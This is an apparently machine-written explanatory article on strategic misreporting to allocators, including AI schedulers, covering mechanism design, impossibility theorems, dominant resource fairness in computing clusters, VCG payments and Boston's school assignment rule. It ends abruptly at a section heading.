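# Strategic misreporting to AI systems that allocate shared resources among many people

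## Why people misreport to an allocator, and what a rule can do about it

Strategic misreporting means giving false information about what one wants or needs to get a larger share of something scarce. It occurs wherever the person dividing it has to rely on people's own accounts of how much they want it, as with machine time, school places, donated kidneys or seats on a course. Economists study it in mechanism design, the theory of which procedures give self-interested people a reason to be honest. The theory applies equally when AI software does the dividing, since the software has little information beyond what its users tell it or show it.

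An AI scheduler has one free hour on a fast machine, and three users want it. The hour is worth 6 to one of them, 5 to another and 3 to the last. The scheduler asks each user what the hour is worth to them. To maximize the total stated value, it gives the hour to whoever states the highest number. If all three are honest, the user who values it at 6 gets it. But users give up nothing by stating a higher number. The user who values the hour at 5 can write 7 and win, the user who values it at 6 is then better off writing 8, and the third user has the same reason to write 9. If the form has a ceiling of 100, all three write 100 and the scheduler has to draw lots. The hour is then worth an average of 14/3, or about 4.7, to its winner, compared with 6 under honest reporting.

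Nothing here depends on there being a single hour. Let the scheduler choose among any set of outcomes, and write v for one user's true values and R for the sum of everyone else's stated values. If the user is honest, the scheduler picks an outcome a that maximises v + R. If the user multiplies every value by some λ greater than 1, it picks an outcome b that maximises λv + R. Two inequalities follow:

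- v(a) + R(a) ≥ v(b) + R(b)
- λv(b) + R(b) ≥ λv(a) + R(a)

Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives (λ − 1)(v(b) − v(a)) ≥ 0, so b is at least as good as a for the user who exaggerates. Scaling up all of one's reported values by the same factor never hurts, and it helps whenever it changes what one gets.

### Reports, rules and honesty

The scheduler is an *allocator*, meaning the person, algorithm or AI system that decides who gets what. A *report* is anything people give the allocator as evidence of their preferences or needs. It may be a number, as here, or a ranking, a message, a rating, or a demonstration of how to do a task. A *misreport* is a report that someone makes differ from their true preference or need to get a better result. Honest mistakes don't count. The *allocation rule* (economists call it a mechanism) is the fixed procedure that turns everyone's reports into an outcome.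 A *principal* is a person whose interests an AI system exists to serve, and the scheduler has three.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no one can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Because this holds for any reports by the others, people don't need to predict them, and those who know more about their rivals have no advantage. If the rule uses a lottery, the definition has to compare chances. It usually requires that an honest report give a person at least as high a chance of their first choice as any lie would, at least as high a chance of getting one of their first two choices, and so on down the list. This is equivalent to requiring that an honest ranking maximise expected utility for any utility numbers that fit the ranking, as Basteck (2025) points out in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*.

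An allocator could remove any reason to lie by ignoring all reports and drawing lots. The problem is hard because the outcome should also be good, and there are two common standards for that. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. *Social welfare* is the sum, or the average, of everyone's benefit. Maximizing social welfare is the stricter standard. Giving the hour to the user who values it at 3 is Pareto efficient, because taking it away would hurt that user, yet it produces half the social welfare of the best choice. Measuring social welfare also requires numbers that mean the same thing for everyone, which a ranking doesn't provide.

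An allocator need not ask for preferences outright. It could hold an auction or several rounds of bargaining, or watch what people click on. For the question of honesty this variety adds nothing, by an argument that economists call the revelation principle. Suppose that some procedure, however elaborate, offers each person a course of action that is best for them whatever the others do. Now build a second procedure in which people simply state their preferences and the allocator carries out, on each one's behalf, the course of action that is best for such preferences. A person who lied would only be instructing the allocator to play badly for them. Honesty is therefore best, and the outcome is the same as before. So if no strategy-proof rule reaches some goal, no cleverer procedure with a safe course of action reaches it either. (The equivalence concerns incentives and leaves psychology aside.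 People may find it much plainer that honesty is best when they pick an object in person than when they hand in a list for a computer to process.)

### When everyone must live with one outcome

How much an allocator can achieve depends on the kind of outcome it must produce. In an allocation with *separate shares*, each person receives something of their own, such as a seat or an hour of machine time. In a *shared decision*, one outcome, such as a robot's route or a language model's behavior, applies to everyone.

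Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a negative result about shared decisions. Suppose that a rule picks one outcome without using chance, that people may rank the options in any strict order, and that at least three options can actually win. If the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one person, fixed in advance, always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes. The theorem does not apply when only two outcomes are possible. In that case majority vote is strategy-proof, because a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. Collecting richer information than rankings does not avoid the problem. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers grades, scores and any other kind of message, and shows that unless the rule is a dictatorship, a person's best message must sometimes depend on what the others send.

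The idea of the proof can be shown with two people, Mia and Sam, who must share one of the options A, B and C. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states that a rule is strategy-proof and lets every option win in some case exactly when it is unanimous and monotonic. Unanimous means that an option everyone ranks first wins. Monotonic means that a winning option still wins if people change their rankings without moving another option above it. Such a rule never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one. If it picked A while both people preferred B, both could move B to first place and A to second. A would still have to win by monotonicity, but unanimity would require B to win.

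Suppose Mia ranks A first and B second, while Sam ranks B first and A second. Only A or B can win, since both people prefer either to C. Say A wins. If Sam moves A to the bottom of his list, B still cannot win, or he would have gained by lying. C cannot win either, since both people rank B above it. So A wins however Sam ranks the options below B. A also wins however Mia ranks the options below A, since otherwise she could gain by reporting B as her second choice. Therefore, whenever Mia ranks A first and Sam ranks B first, Mia gets her first choice.

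The last step is to show that the same person decides every conflict. Suppose Mia decided when her favourite was A and Sam's was B, but Sam decided when her favourite was A and his was C. If Sam likes B best, C next and A least, an honest report gets him A. If he names C as his favourite instead, he becomes the one who decides and gets C, which he prefers. The rule would then not be strategy-proof, so Mia must decide both conflicts. The same reasoning links any two conflicts in which one of the two people has the same favourite. Writing Mia's favourite first, (A, B) links to (A, C), then to (B, C), then to (B, A), and so on through every possible conflict, so one person decides them all. With only two options, the argument fails because neither person has the same favourite in (A, B) as in (B, A).

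This view comes from *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (Root and Ahn, 2020), which extends it to more people by holding all but two reports fixed. It also shows that the theorem can fail when preferences are restricted, because the proof needs Sam to be free to hold any ranking. If the options lie along a line, like room temperatures, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the allocator can choose the median of the reported favourites. Someone whose favourite is above the median can move it only by reporting a value below it, which pushes the result further from what they want. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, treats this as the standard way to avoid the problem. It works to the extent that people's preferences fit the assumption, and it is far from obvious that they do when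 the options are ways for a robot or a language model to behave.

Adding chance to a voting rule helps less than one might hope. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a strategy-proof voting rule with a random element can only be a lottery over rules in which one person, the dictator, settles the outcome and rules in which only two outcomes are possible. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) spells out that if the rule must also be Pareto efficient, it can only be a lottery over dictators. Such a lottery is fair in a way, but it can be very wasteful. Suppose that Mia and Sam must agree on one software environment for a machine. Mia values A at 10 and B at 0, Sam values B at 10 and A at 0, and both value C at 9. Drawing a dictator by lot gives each of them 5 on average, while C, which the lottery never selects, would give each of them 9.

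### When each person gets a share of their own

The argument that leads to a dictator weakens when each person gets a separate share. If Mia and Sam each want one time slot, they conflict only when both want the same slot, and a conflict over slot X has no favourite in common with a conflict over slot Y. An allocator can therefore give Mia first claim on X and Sam first claim on Y and still have a strategy-proof rule. Root and Ahn describe the two settings as almost opposite constraints on one problem, since the first requires everybody to get the same object and the second forbids any two people from doing so. The second is much milder because people care only about their own share. Sam has no wish to change Mia's slot for its own sake, so the wide variety of rankings that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite proof relies on never arises.

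The simplest good rule here is *random serial dictatorship*, which many papers call random priority. The allocator puts people in random order and gives each in turn the remaining object they ranked highest, so each person dictates only their own share. Honesty is best because a person's report affects only which of the remaining objects they get, not their place in the order or what earlier people leave behind. The result is also Pareto efficient once the order is known. The first person gets their favourite object and could only lose by a change, the second gets their favourite of those left, and so on. People with the same preferences also have the same chance of getting each object, since all n! orders of n people are equally likely.

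Counterexamples have shown that random serial dictatorship is not the only rule with these three properties, though economists long suspected it was. The alternatives are peculiar, however, and Basteck proves that random serial dictatorship is the only such rule if the honesty requirement is made slightly stronger. The stronger requirement is that the probability of an assignment must not fall when everyone ranks their own part of it at least as high as before. Other researchers took quite different strategy-proof and efficient rules, assigned the roles in them at random, and got random serial dictatorship again.

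### What honesty costs

Suppose Mia values slot X at 10 and slot Y at 9, while Sam values X at 10 and Y at 0. Both rank X first, so who gets it depends on the order in which they choose.

| Who picks first | Mia gets | Sam gets | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | X (10) | Y (0) | 10 |
| Sam | Y (9) | X (10) | 19 |

Random serial dictatorship yields 14.5 on average, and the best assignment yields 19. The rule falls short because a ranking does not show that Mia hardly minds which slot she gets.

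The allocator could instead ask people how strongly they want each option, on a scale from 0 to 10, and choose the assignment with the highest sum. With honest reports, Mia gets Y, which is worth 9 to her. If she rates Y at 0, her report looks just like Sam's, the two possible assignments tie at 10, and a coin toss gives her X half the time. Her average rises to 9.5, while Sam's falls from 10 to 5. The total is 14.5 again, so the extra information the allocator collected has not improved the result.

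In this example, random serial dictatorship fails only on social welfare. Moving to the best assignment would leave Mia half a point worse off, so she would not accept it. With three people, the rule can miss improvements that everyone would accept. Suppose Mia values slots X, Y and Z at 10, 8 and 0, while Sam and a third user, Lee, both value them at 10, 2 and 0. All three rank the slots the same way, so each person has a one-third chance of each slot, with an expected value of 6 for Mia and 4 for each of the others. Giving Mia Y for certain and tossing a coin between Sam and Lee for X would raise these expected values to 8 for Mia and 5 for each of the others. An assignment is *ex ante* efficient, or efficient when judged by expected utility before the draw, if no such improvement is possible.

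In *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, Zhou (1990) proved that when three or more people report utilities and each receives one object without paying, no rule is at once strategy-proof, ex ante efficient and symmetric. Symmetric means that people with the same utilities do equally well. A rule can have any two of these properties. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had earlier proposed giving everyone an equal budget of artificial money and letting a market set prices for chances at each object. Their procedure is efficient and leaves nobody envious, but *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money* (2011) notes that people can sometimes gain by misreporting under it.

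Ex ante efficiency is arguably too much to ask of a rule that uses only rankings, so *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) defines a weaker standard. A random assignment is *ordinally* efficient if no other assignment gives everybody at least as good a chance of their first choice, of one of their first two, and so on, while giving somebody a strictly better chance. Rankings alone are enough to check this, and random serial dictatorship still fails. Suppose Ana and Ben rank four slots in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, while Cleo and Dev rank them 2, 1, 4, 3. Averaged over every order in which the four could choose, Ana gets slot 1 with probability 5/12, slot 2 with 1/12, slot 3 with 5/12 and slot 4 with 1/12. All four would do better if Ana and Ben tossed a coin for slots 1 and 3, and Cleo and Dev tossed one for slots 2 and 4. Ana's chance of her first choice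 would rise to 1/2, and her chance of her last would fall to zero.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's rule, *probabilistic serial*, finds this better lottery. It treats each slot as a cake of size one. Everyone eats from their favourite remaining cake at the same speed, and the amount a person eats of a slot is their probability of getting it. But people can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose Cleo and Dev instead rank the slots 2, 4, 3, 1, and Ana values slot 1 at 10, slot 2 at 9 and the others at nothing. If Ana is honest, she gets half of slot 1 and half of slot 3, worth 5. If she claims to like slot 2 best, she eats a third of it before it runs out, then shares what is left of slot 1, and finishes with a third each of slots 1, 2 and 3, worth about 6.3.

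Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that when four or more people each receive one object, no rule is strategy-proof, ordinally efficient and fair in the sense of giving equal chances to people with equal rankings. With three or fewer people, random serial dictatorship meets all three conditions, as Mennle and Seuken (2020) note in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*. Strategy-proofness can be split into three requirements on what happens when a person swaps two neighbouring objects in their ranking. The chances of getting objects ranked above the pair must not change, the same must hold for objects ranked below it, and if any chances do change, the object that moves up must become likelier and the other less likely. Mennle and Seuken show that the impossibility holds even without the third requirement. Probabilistic serial breaks only the requirement about lower-ranked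 objects. Ana exploited this when she swapped slots 1 and 2, which cut her chance of slot 3 from a half to a third.

These impossibility results can apply even to a job queue, where everyone wants to be early. *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (Sethuraman and Ye, 2014) examines that case. If every job simply has a deadline, with earlier slots strictly better until then and nothing gained afterwards, probabilistic serial is strategy-proof, efficient and fair. But if users may also be indifferent among some of the slots, such as between finishing at two and finishing at three, the impossibility returns for four or more users. Very little private information is therefore enough to produce it, since all users still agree that later is never better.

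Requiring a rule to be truthful can severely reduce social welfare in the worst case. *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* (2014) gives a bound for n people whose utilities share a common scale. For any k up to n, there are cases in which the best assignment has social welfare k and no truthful rule can guarantee more than about k²/n. With 100 people and a best possible welfare of 10, that is about 1. These cases are constructed to be bad, so they are a poor guide to a typical day on a cluster. Ordinal inefficiency is a milder failure, but it is not rare. When every object is unique, the share of preference profiles at which random serial dictatorship is ordinally efficient shrinks towards zero as the numbers of people and objects grow.

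### Payments

Charging people money can restore honest reporting without giving up social welfare. The general method is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. The allocator picks the outcome with the largest sum of stated values and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others, which is the total value the others could have had without that person minus the total they actually get. In the example with slots X and Y, honest reports give Sam X and Mia Y. Without Sam, Mia would have had X, so Sam pays 10 − 9 = 1. Without Mia, Sam would still have had X, so Mia pays nothing and keeps her 9. If she calls Y worthless and wins the coin toss, she gets X but owes the 10 that Sam has lost, and ends with nothing. In general, a person's net benefit is their own true value plus the others' stated values, minus an amount that their report cannot affect. An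 honest report makes the allocator maximise the sum of those two values, so no other report can leave the person better off. The argument works for shared decisions as well as for separate shares.

The method needs real money, which people value in the same units as the outcome and can spend on other things. Law and common morality rule out charging for school places or kidneys, colleagues who share a cluster seldom pay one another, and where incomes differ widely, the value people state in money reflects their wealth as well as their need. *Aggregation* lists further obstacles. Finding the best outcome can be computationally intractable when people want bundles of things, the payments may raise almost no revenue or require a subsidy, and the method is vulnerable to collusion and to bidders who invent extra identities. Most of the allocators in later sections cannot use payments.

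### Three kinds of group

The word "group" has three meanings in this subject, and arguments go wrong when they switch between them. It can mean the whole population whose benefits the allocator adds up, as in the definition of social welfare, a *coalition* of people who misreport together, or an organisation that reports on behalf of its members.

Strategy-proofness protects only against misreports by individuals. A rule is *group strategy-proof* if no coalition can misreport jointly so that at least one member gains and none loses. A weaker version rules out only misreports from which every member gains. For shared decisions with strict rankings, every strategy-proof rule is also group strategy-proof. This is not always true when people receive separate shares, because one person may be able to change another's share without making their own worse, and could offer to do so for payment.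 Among rules that do not use chance, a strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof exactly when nobody can change another's share in this way. Root and Ahn note that checking pairs is enough, since a larger coalition can gain only if some pair can.

Serial dictatorship is group strategy-proof if the order of picking is fixed in advance, but not if the order is drawn at random for fairness. Nor is any other rule that is Pareto efficient after the draw and treats people symmetrically. Under random serial dictatorship, for example, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev can agree that Ana and Ben will rank slot 2 last and that Cleo and Dev will rank slot 1 last. Neither pair then takes the slot the other pair most wants, and all four get the better lottery that they could not get by reporting honestly. Nobody is harmed here because all four take part, but a coalition of only some users may harm the rest.

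The protection can also lead to very unequal allocations when people want more than one thing. Root and Ahn show that once each person may receive two or more objects, the only rules that are both group strategy-proof and Pareto efficient are sequential dictatorships. Under these rules, people choose one at a time, each taking everything they want from what is left, and earlier choices may determine who goes next. With course timetables or bundles of processors and memory, the last people to choose can end up with very little.

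An organisation that reports for its members, such as a hospital that enters its patients in a kidney exchange, controls many entries. It can coordinate false reports that individual patients would have to form a coalition to arrange, and it can also leave some patients out altogether. A rule under which no patient could gain by lying may therefore still let the hospital gain by misreporting.

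## Computing clusters that divide processors and memory among users

A computing cluster is a pool of machines that many people share through a scheduler, a program that decides whose work runs where. Shared computers are probably the oldest large-scale example of software dividing a scarce resource among people who have a reason to mislead it. A fair-share scheduler for Unix dates from 1984. Each user receives a separate share of the cluster, often without paying for each job.

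Some of these users game the scheduler. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two examples from industry. A cloud provider set separate quotas for "map" tasks, which process pieces of a dataset, and "reduce" tasks, which combine the results. Users who noticed that the map quota was low ran their map work in the reduce slots. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, say 80% of the time, and users padded their programs with busy-loops, code that occupies a processor without computing anything useful. The talk names neither company and does not count the users involved, so it doesn't show how common such gaming is. But gaming can do more harm than a false report alone, because the busy-loops used up machine time.

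### From one resource to several

If a cluster had only processors to divide, the usual rule would be *max-min fairness*. It raises everyone's allocation at the same rate, stops for each user who has reached their stated demand, and continues for the others until no processors are left. If one of three users wants only 20% of the processors, that user gets 20% and the others get 40% each. Users gain nothing by overstating their demand. A user who ends up short gets the common level, and a bigger claim would not raise it, while a user who got everything they needed has no use for more. *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness* (2020) proves that the rule is strategy-proof, efficient and fair when users know their demands.

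Jobs need several resources in different proportions. On a 2,000-machine cluster at Facebook in October 2010, most tasks needed about two processors and 2 GB of memory, but some needed much more of one or the other. Schedulers of the time divided each machine into identical slots and applied max-min fairness to the number of slots. Part of a machine sits idle if it has too few slots, and tasks overload it if it has too many.

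One could instead add up each user's percentages of all the resources and equalise the totals. Suppose a cluster has 70 processors and 70 GB of memory. Mia's tasks need 2 processors and 2 GB each, and Sam's need 1 processor and 2 GB. Equal totals give Mia 15 tasks and Sam 20. Mia holds only 43% of each resource, so she would do better with a private cluster half the size. To rule this out, Ghodsi and colleagues wanted a *share guarantee*, under which each of n users does at least as well as they would with 1/n of the cluster to themselves.

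### Dominant resource fairness

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011) introduced a rule that meets this condition and is strategy-proof. A user's *dominant resource* is the one their tasks use most, measured as a fraction of the cluster's total. Their *dominant share* is the fraction of that resource they receive. The rule, called dominant resource fairness (DRF), applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares.

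The standard example has 9 processors, 18 GB of memory and two users, A and B.

| User | Processors per task | Memory per task | Dominant resource | Tasks run | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (1/9 of total) | 4 GB (2/9 of total) | Memory | 3 | 3 processors, 12 GB |
| B | 3 (1/3 of total) | 1 GB (1/18 of total) | Processors | 2 | 6 processors, 2 GB |

Suppose A runs y tasks and B runs z. Their dominant shares are 2y/9 and z/3, which are equal when y = 1.5z. Together the tasks need y + 3z processors and 4y + z gigabytes of memory, and the limits are 9 processors and 18 GB. Substituting for y turns these limits into 4.5z ≤ 9 and 7z ≤ 18. The processors run out first, at z = 2 and y = 3, when both users have a dominant share of two thirds. The remaining 4 GB stays idle because neither user can run anything without processors. Whenever there is room, a working scheduler starts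 a task for the user whose dominant share is currently smallest, so it doesn't need to solve equations.

Suppose A claims to need 2 processors per task instead of 1. Each of A's tasks then appears to take 2/9 of each resource, and the processors run out when both users' dominant shares reach one half. A gets 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for 2.25 real tasks instead of 3. (The model allows fractions of a task.) If A instead doubles the memory claim to 8 GB, A's dominant share rises to 80%, but A receives 14.4 GB and only 1.8 processors, and so runs 1.8 tasks. B doesn't gain either. Claiming 2 GB per task gets B extra memory it can't use and the same 2 tasks, while claiming 6 processors per task halves B's memory and leaves B with one task.

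*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives a short proof that covers every possible lie if all users need some of every resource. Let x be the common dominant share when a user is honest and x′ the common dominant share when that user lies.

- If x′ ≤ x, the liar gets at most a fraction x′ of any resource, including the one that is truly dominant for them. That is no more than before.
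- If x′ > x, all the other users get more of every resource. Take a resource that ran out under honest reporting. The others now use more of it, so less is left for the liar.

An honest user receives resources in exactly the proportions their tasks need, so getting less of any one of them means running fewer tasks.

Rules designed to fill the cluster more completely can lose this protection. One such rule gives each user an equal fraction of every resource and lets them trade in a competitive market, much like Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme with artificial money. In the example, the market would use all the processors and memory, and B would run 1.64 tasks. B could raise that to 1.8 by claiming to need 2 GB per task. A scheduler that only maximises utilisation is even easier to manipulate. If two users have identical jobs that need mostly memory, the one who exaggerates how many processors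 each task needs appears to make better use of the machines, so the scheduler runs that user's jobs first.

Parkes and colleagues also prove that under DRF, no group can misreport so that every member gains. But when some users need none of a certain resource, one member can help another without losing anything. In their example, a user falsely claims to need a resource that a friend's competitor depends on. The resource runs out early, and the competitor's allocation stops growing. The friend's dominant share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the competitor's falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the liar's stays the same.

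### The cost in social welfare

Equalising dominant shares can result in low social welfare. Parkes and colleagues measure a user's benefit by the dominant share they can actually use. Suppose a cluster has m kinds of resource, with one specialist for each kind who needs only that resource, and many generalists who need all kinds equally. Giving each specialist all of their resource yields social welfare of m. DRF gives each of the n users a dominant share of 1/(n − m + 1). With 4 resources and 100 users, these shares add up to 1.03, compared with a best possible total of 4.

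The loss never exceeds a factor of m. Under the share guarantee each user gets at least 1/n, so the total is at least 1, and no allocation can exceed m because every unit of benefit uses up an equal fraction of some resource. Parkes and colleagues prove that no other strategy-proof rule can guarantee more, since with enough users each such rule has cases in which it achieves barely 1/m of the best social welfare. When there are thousands of generalists, an honest one gets almost nothing. A rule that favoured specialists would tempt generalists to pose as them, because even the small amounts of other resources that a near-specialist needs would be more than an honest generalist gets.

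The same bound applies to any rule with the share guarantee, and to any rule under which nobody prefers another user's allocation to their own. To avoid this bound, a designer would therefore have to drop both kinds of fairness as well as strategy-proofness. For a cluster that divides only processors and memory, the worst case is a loss of half, which occurs only with an extreme mix of users.

### Tasks that cannot be split

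A more practical problem is that a task often cannot run with only half the memory it needs. When tasks are indivisible, DRF remains strategy-proof but can leave usable capacity idle. No rule for such tasks is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient while also honouring the share guarantee. Suppose Mia and Sam share 18 GB and each has tasks that need 10 GB. A Pareto efficient rule has to run a task for one of them, say Mia. Sam can then claim that his tasks need only 9 GB. Half the machine would be enough for one such task, so the share guarantee entitles him to 9 GB. The other 9 GB is too little for Mia, so an efficient rule gives it to Sam for a second supposed task. He now has 18 GB and runs one of his real tasks. Sam gains by *under*stating his need, which a scheduler looking for inflated requests would miss. Parkes and colleagues propose a rule that gives up strategy-proofness but keeps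 Pareto efficiency and the share guarantee, and also limits envy.

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, make this problem more pressing because a training job may need eight at once and be unable to start with seven. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a design document for a cluster scheduler, treats graphics processors as a resource alongside ordinary processors and memory. The scheduler starts the next task for the job with the smallest dominant share. Parkes and colleagues point out that this task-by-task version of DRF does not always meet the share guarantee. It is unclear how often people exploit such gaps on accelerators, because the gaming that Ghodsi and colleagues described predates the surge in demand for these chips.

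### Lending out idle machines

Demand also changes over time. A research group that has contributed machines to a pool may need none of them this week and three times its contribution the next. Lending out idle machines is a main purpose of sharing, but it undermines the assumption that users gain nothing from machines beyond their needs, since spare processors can, for instance, run duplicate copies of tasks in case one fails. *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* (Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, 2018) therefore assumes that each unit is worth a high value H to a user up to their demand and a low value L beyond it.

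Suppose Mia and Sam have each contributed one machine. Mia needs two and Sam needs none, so max-min fairness gives Mia both. But if Sam claims to need one, he keeps a machine he doesn't need, worth L to him, and Mia loses one she does need, worth H to her. No efficient rule can prevent such claims when L is above zero. When neither needs a machine, an efficient rule still hands out both, so at least one person gets fewer than two. That person can claim to need two, and the rule must then provide both.

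Keeping a record of past use does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose spare machines are worthless to users, and the scheduler divides three machines a day to equalise the users' running totals. Mia needs three machines every day, Sam needs three on days 1 and 3, and Lee needs three on day 2.

| Mia's report on day 1 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Mia's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (needs 3) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 3.375 |
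| False (needs 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

Going without on day 1 lowers Mia's running total, which strengthens her claim on the following days. Lee ends up worse off, with a total that falls from 2.25 to 1.5.

Freeman and colleagues' main proposal is *flexible lending*. Each user starts with one token for every unit they will contribute over the whole period, and gives up one token for every unit they receive. (These tokens are bookkeeping entries, unrelated to the tokens of text that language models process.) When demand exceeds supply, the scheduler divides the machines in proportion to contributions, but gives nobody more than they asked for or have tokens to cover. When supply exceeds demand, the scheduler gives everyone what they asked for, then hands out the surplus and deducts tokens for that too.

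This makes the rule strategy-proof. Each user receives a fixed number of units in total, so a lie can only change when they arrive. A user who exaggerates uses a token on a unit worth L, when the same token might have obtained one worth H later. A user who understates gives up a unit worth H today and later gets back one worth at most H. The argument depends on having only two levels of value, and Freeman and colleagues note that adding even a middle level would complicate matters considerably.

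Honesty has a drawback here too. Users who need nothing for a while must still accept surplus machines and spend tokens on them, so they may run out of tokens just before a busy day. In the worst case, they get only half the benefit they would have had by keeping their machines to themselves. Flexible lending also approaches full efficiency as the number of rounds R grows, if users are alike and demand in one round is independent of demand in the next. The proof shows that it comes close with probability at least 1 − n³/R^(1/3), where n is the number of users. For ten users, this bound is positive only when R exceeds a billion.

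Freeman and colleagues ran simulations using a month of data, divided into 15-minute rounds, from a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines. Flexible lending achieved 97% of the social welfare of max-min fairness. No user got less than 98% of what a fixed share would have given them, and the average user got 15 times as much. That average was driven by users who usually needed nothing but occasionally needed a great deal. The simulation assumed honest reports under both rules. Since max-min fairness gives people a reason to lie in this setting, its real advantage is probably smaller than 3%.

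For users who insist on the full share guarantee, Freeman and colleagues offer a stricter rule that alternates periods of borrowing and repayment. It is strategy-proof if each period lasts one or two rounds, but if each lasts three, a user can sometimes gain by asking for less at the start. *Stateful Dominant Resource Fairness*, by Sadok, Campista and Costa, extends DRF to take past allocations into account, and *Karma*, by Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), accounts for past use with a system of credits.

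### Learning what people need

All these rules rely on the demands users state, but users often do not know what their jobs need. *UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling* explains that a job's needs vary over time and with its input, and that people who create jobs through convenience tools may know little about the jobs. They use default settings or cautious guesses at peak use. The resulting overestimates are honest, but they keep unused memory from other users just as deliberate exaggeration does.

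A scheduler can measure consumption instead of relying on users' requests. Google's Autopilot, for example, uses a job's past consumption to set its processor and memory limits. Users can then no longer gain by requesting more than they need, but they can still misreport by making their programs consume more. Whether they gain from this depends on the allocation rule. The search company's 80% threshold rewarded users for adding busy-loops. Under DRF, if user A wasted an extra processor on every task, A would drop from 3 tasks to 2.25, just as if A had claimed to need it.

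*Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness* addresses the case where neither the users nor the scheduler knows the demands at first. The scheduler allocates resources over many rounds. Users report how well their allocation served them, and the scheduler keeps upper and lower confidence bounds on how much each user needs per unit of work. The paper counts idle or over-allocated resources as a loss only to the extent that someone else goes short. Users can still misreport their feedback, for instance by claiming poor performance when they had enough. The exact guarantees of max-min fairness become approximate, but improve over the rounds.

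If an allocator can pay people, it can learn their preferences and set the payments to reward honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) studies an electricity grid that needs households to shift some of their heating or cooling. Few people could put a price on the discomfort, but most can say which of two schedules they would prefer. The planner asks each household a fixed number of these questions and estimates the household's costs from the answers. It then picks the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost and makes Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which here pay each household for the costs it saves the others.

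A household can answer any question falsely, and no single answer proves that it lied, because the model assumes that even honest people choose somewhat at random. But the payments tie each household's interest to the estimated total cost, so it can gain from lying only to the extent that the estimates from honest answers would have been wrong. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of questions, so halving the gain takes about four times as many questions. In a version with repeated rounds, the planner alternates between asking questions and using the answers. The average gain per round falls roughly in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

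Landolt and colleagues also simulated households that answered 1,000 questions as if their costs were higher or lower than they really were. The true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5. For comparison, they tried a scheme that pays people their estimated costs. The table gives the largest change in a household's net benefit in any run.

| Shift in pretended cost | Paid their estimated cost | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments |
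|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Exaggeration clearly helps the household that does it under the simple scheme, and hardly helps under the other. But the households were simulated, and their costs had exactly the form the planner assumed. The proof also relies on that form, and on the planner knowing how randomly people choose. If real preferences do not fit the model, asking more questions will not remove the remaining error, and the bound on what a liar can gain no longer holds.

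## Boston's school assignment before 2005, which rewarded strategic ranking

Unlike the electricity planner, a school district can't use payments to keep families honest. It has to assign seats using families' rankings of schools and each school's *priorities*, the order in which the school must take its applicants. From 1999 to 2005, Boston used a rule under which a child could lose a seat because the family ranked schools honestly. Economists call this rule the Boston mechanism, or *immediate acceptance*. Cambridge, Denver, Minneapolis, Seattle and Tampa have also used versions of it.

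### How the rule worked

Each family listed up to five schools, and a computer went through the lists in rounds.

1. In the first round, each school considers only the students who listed it first. It gives them seats in order of priority until it runs out of seats or of such students. These seats are final.
2. In the second round, each school that still has seats considers the remaining students who listed it second.
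3. Later rounds do the same for third, fourth and fifth choices.

Most Boston schools gave first priority to children who already attended the school or one that fed into it. Siblings of current pupils came next, with those living in the school's walk zone ahead of the others. Other children from the walk zone followed, and then everyone else. Walk-zone priority applied to only half of a school's seats. A random number broke ties.

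Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 prefer A to B and B to C, while student 3 prefers B to C and C to A. School A gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3. School B gives priority to student 1, then 3, then 2. If all three list the schools honestly, student 2 gets A and student 3 gets B in the first round. B is then full, so student 1 ends up at C. If student 1 lists B first instead, student 1 gets B in the first round because they have priority over student 3 there.

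| Student | Honest lists | Student 1 lists B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C (third choice) | B (second choice) |
| 2 | A (first choice) | A (first choice) |
| 3 | B (first choice) | C (second choice) |

With honest lists, student 1 has *justified envy*, meaning that the student prefers a school that admitted someone with lower priority there. Student 1 had the highest priority at B but lost the seat by listing B second. In effect, each school ranked applicants by how high they had listed it and used the official priorities only to break ties. Deferred acceptance, which later replaced this rule, holds seats provisionally and would have given student 1 the seat at B on an honest list.

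### What Boston's families did

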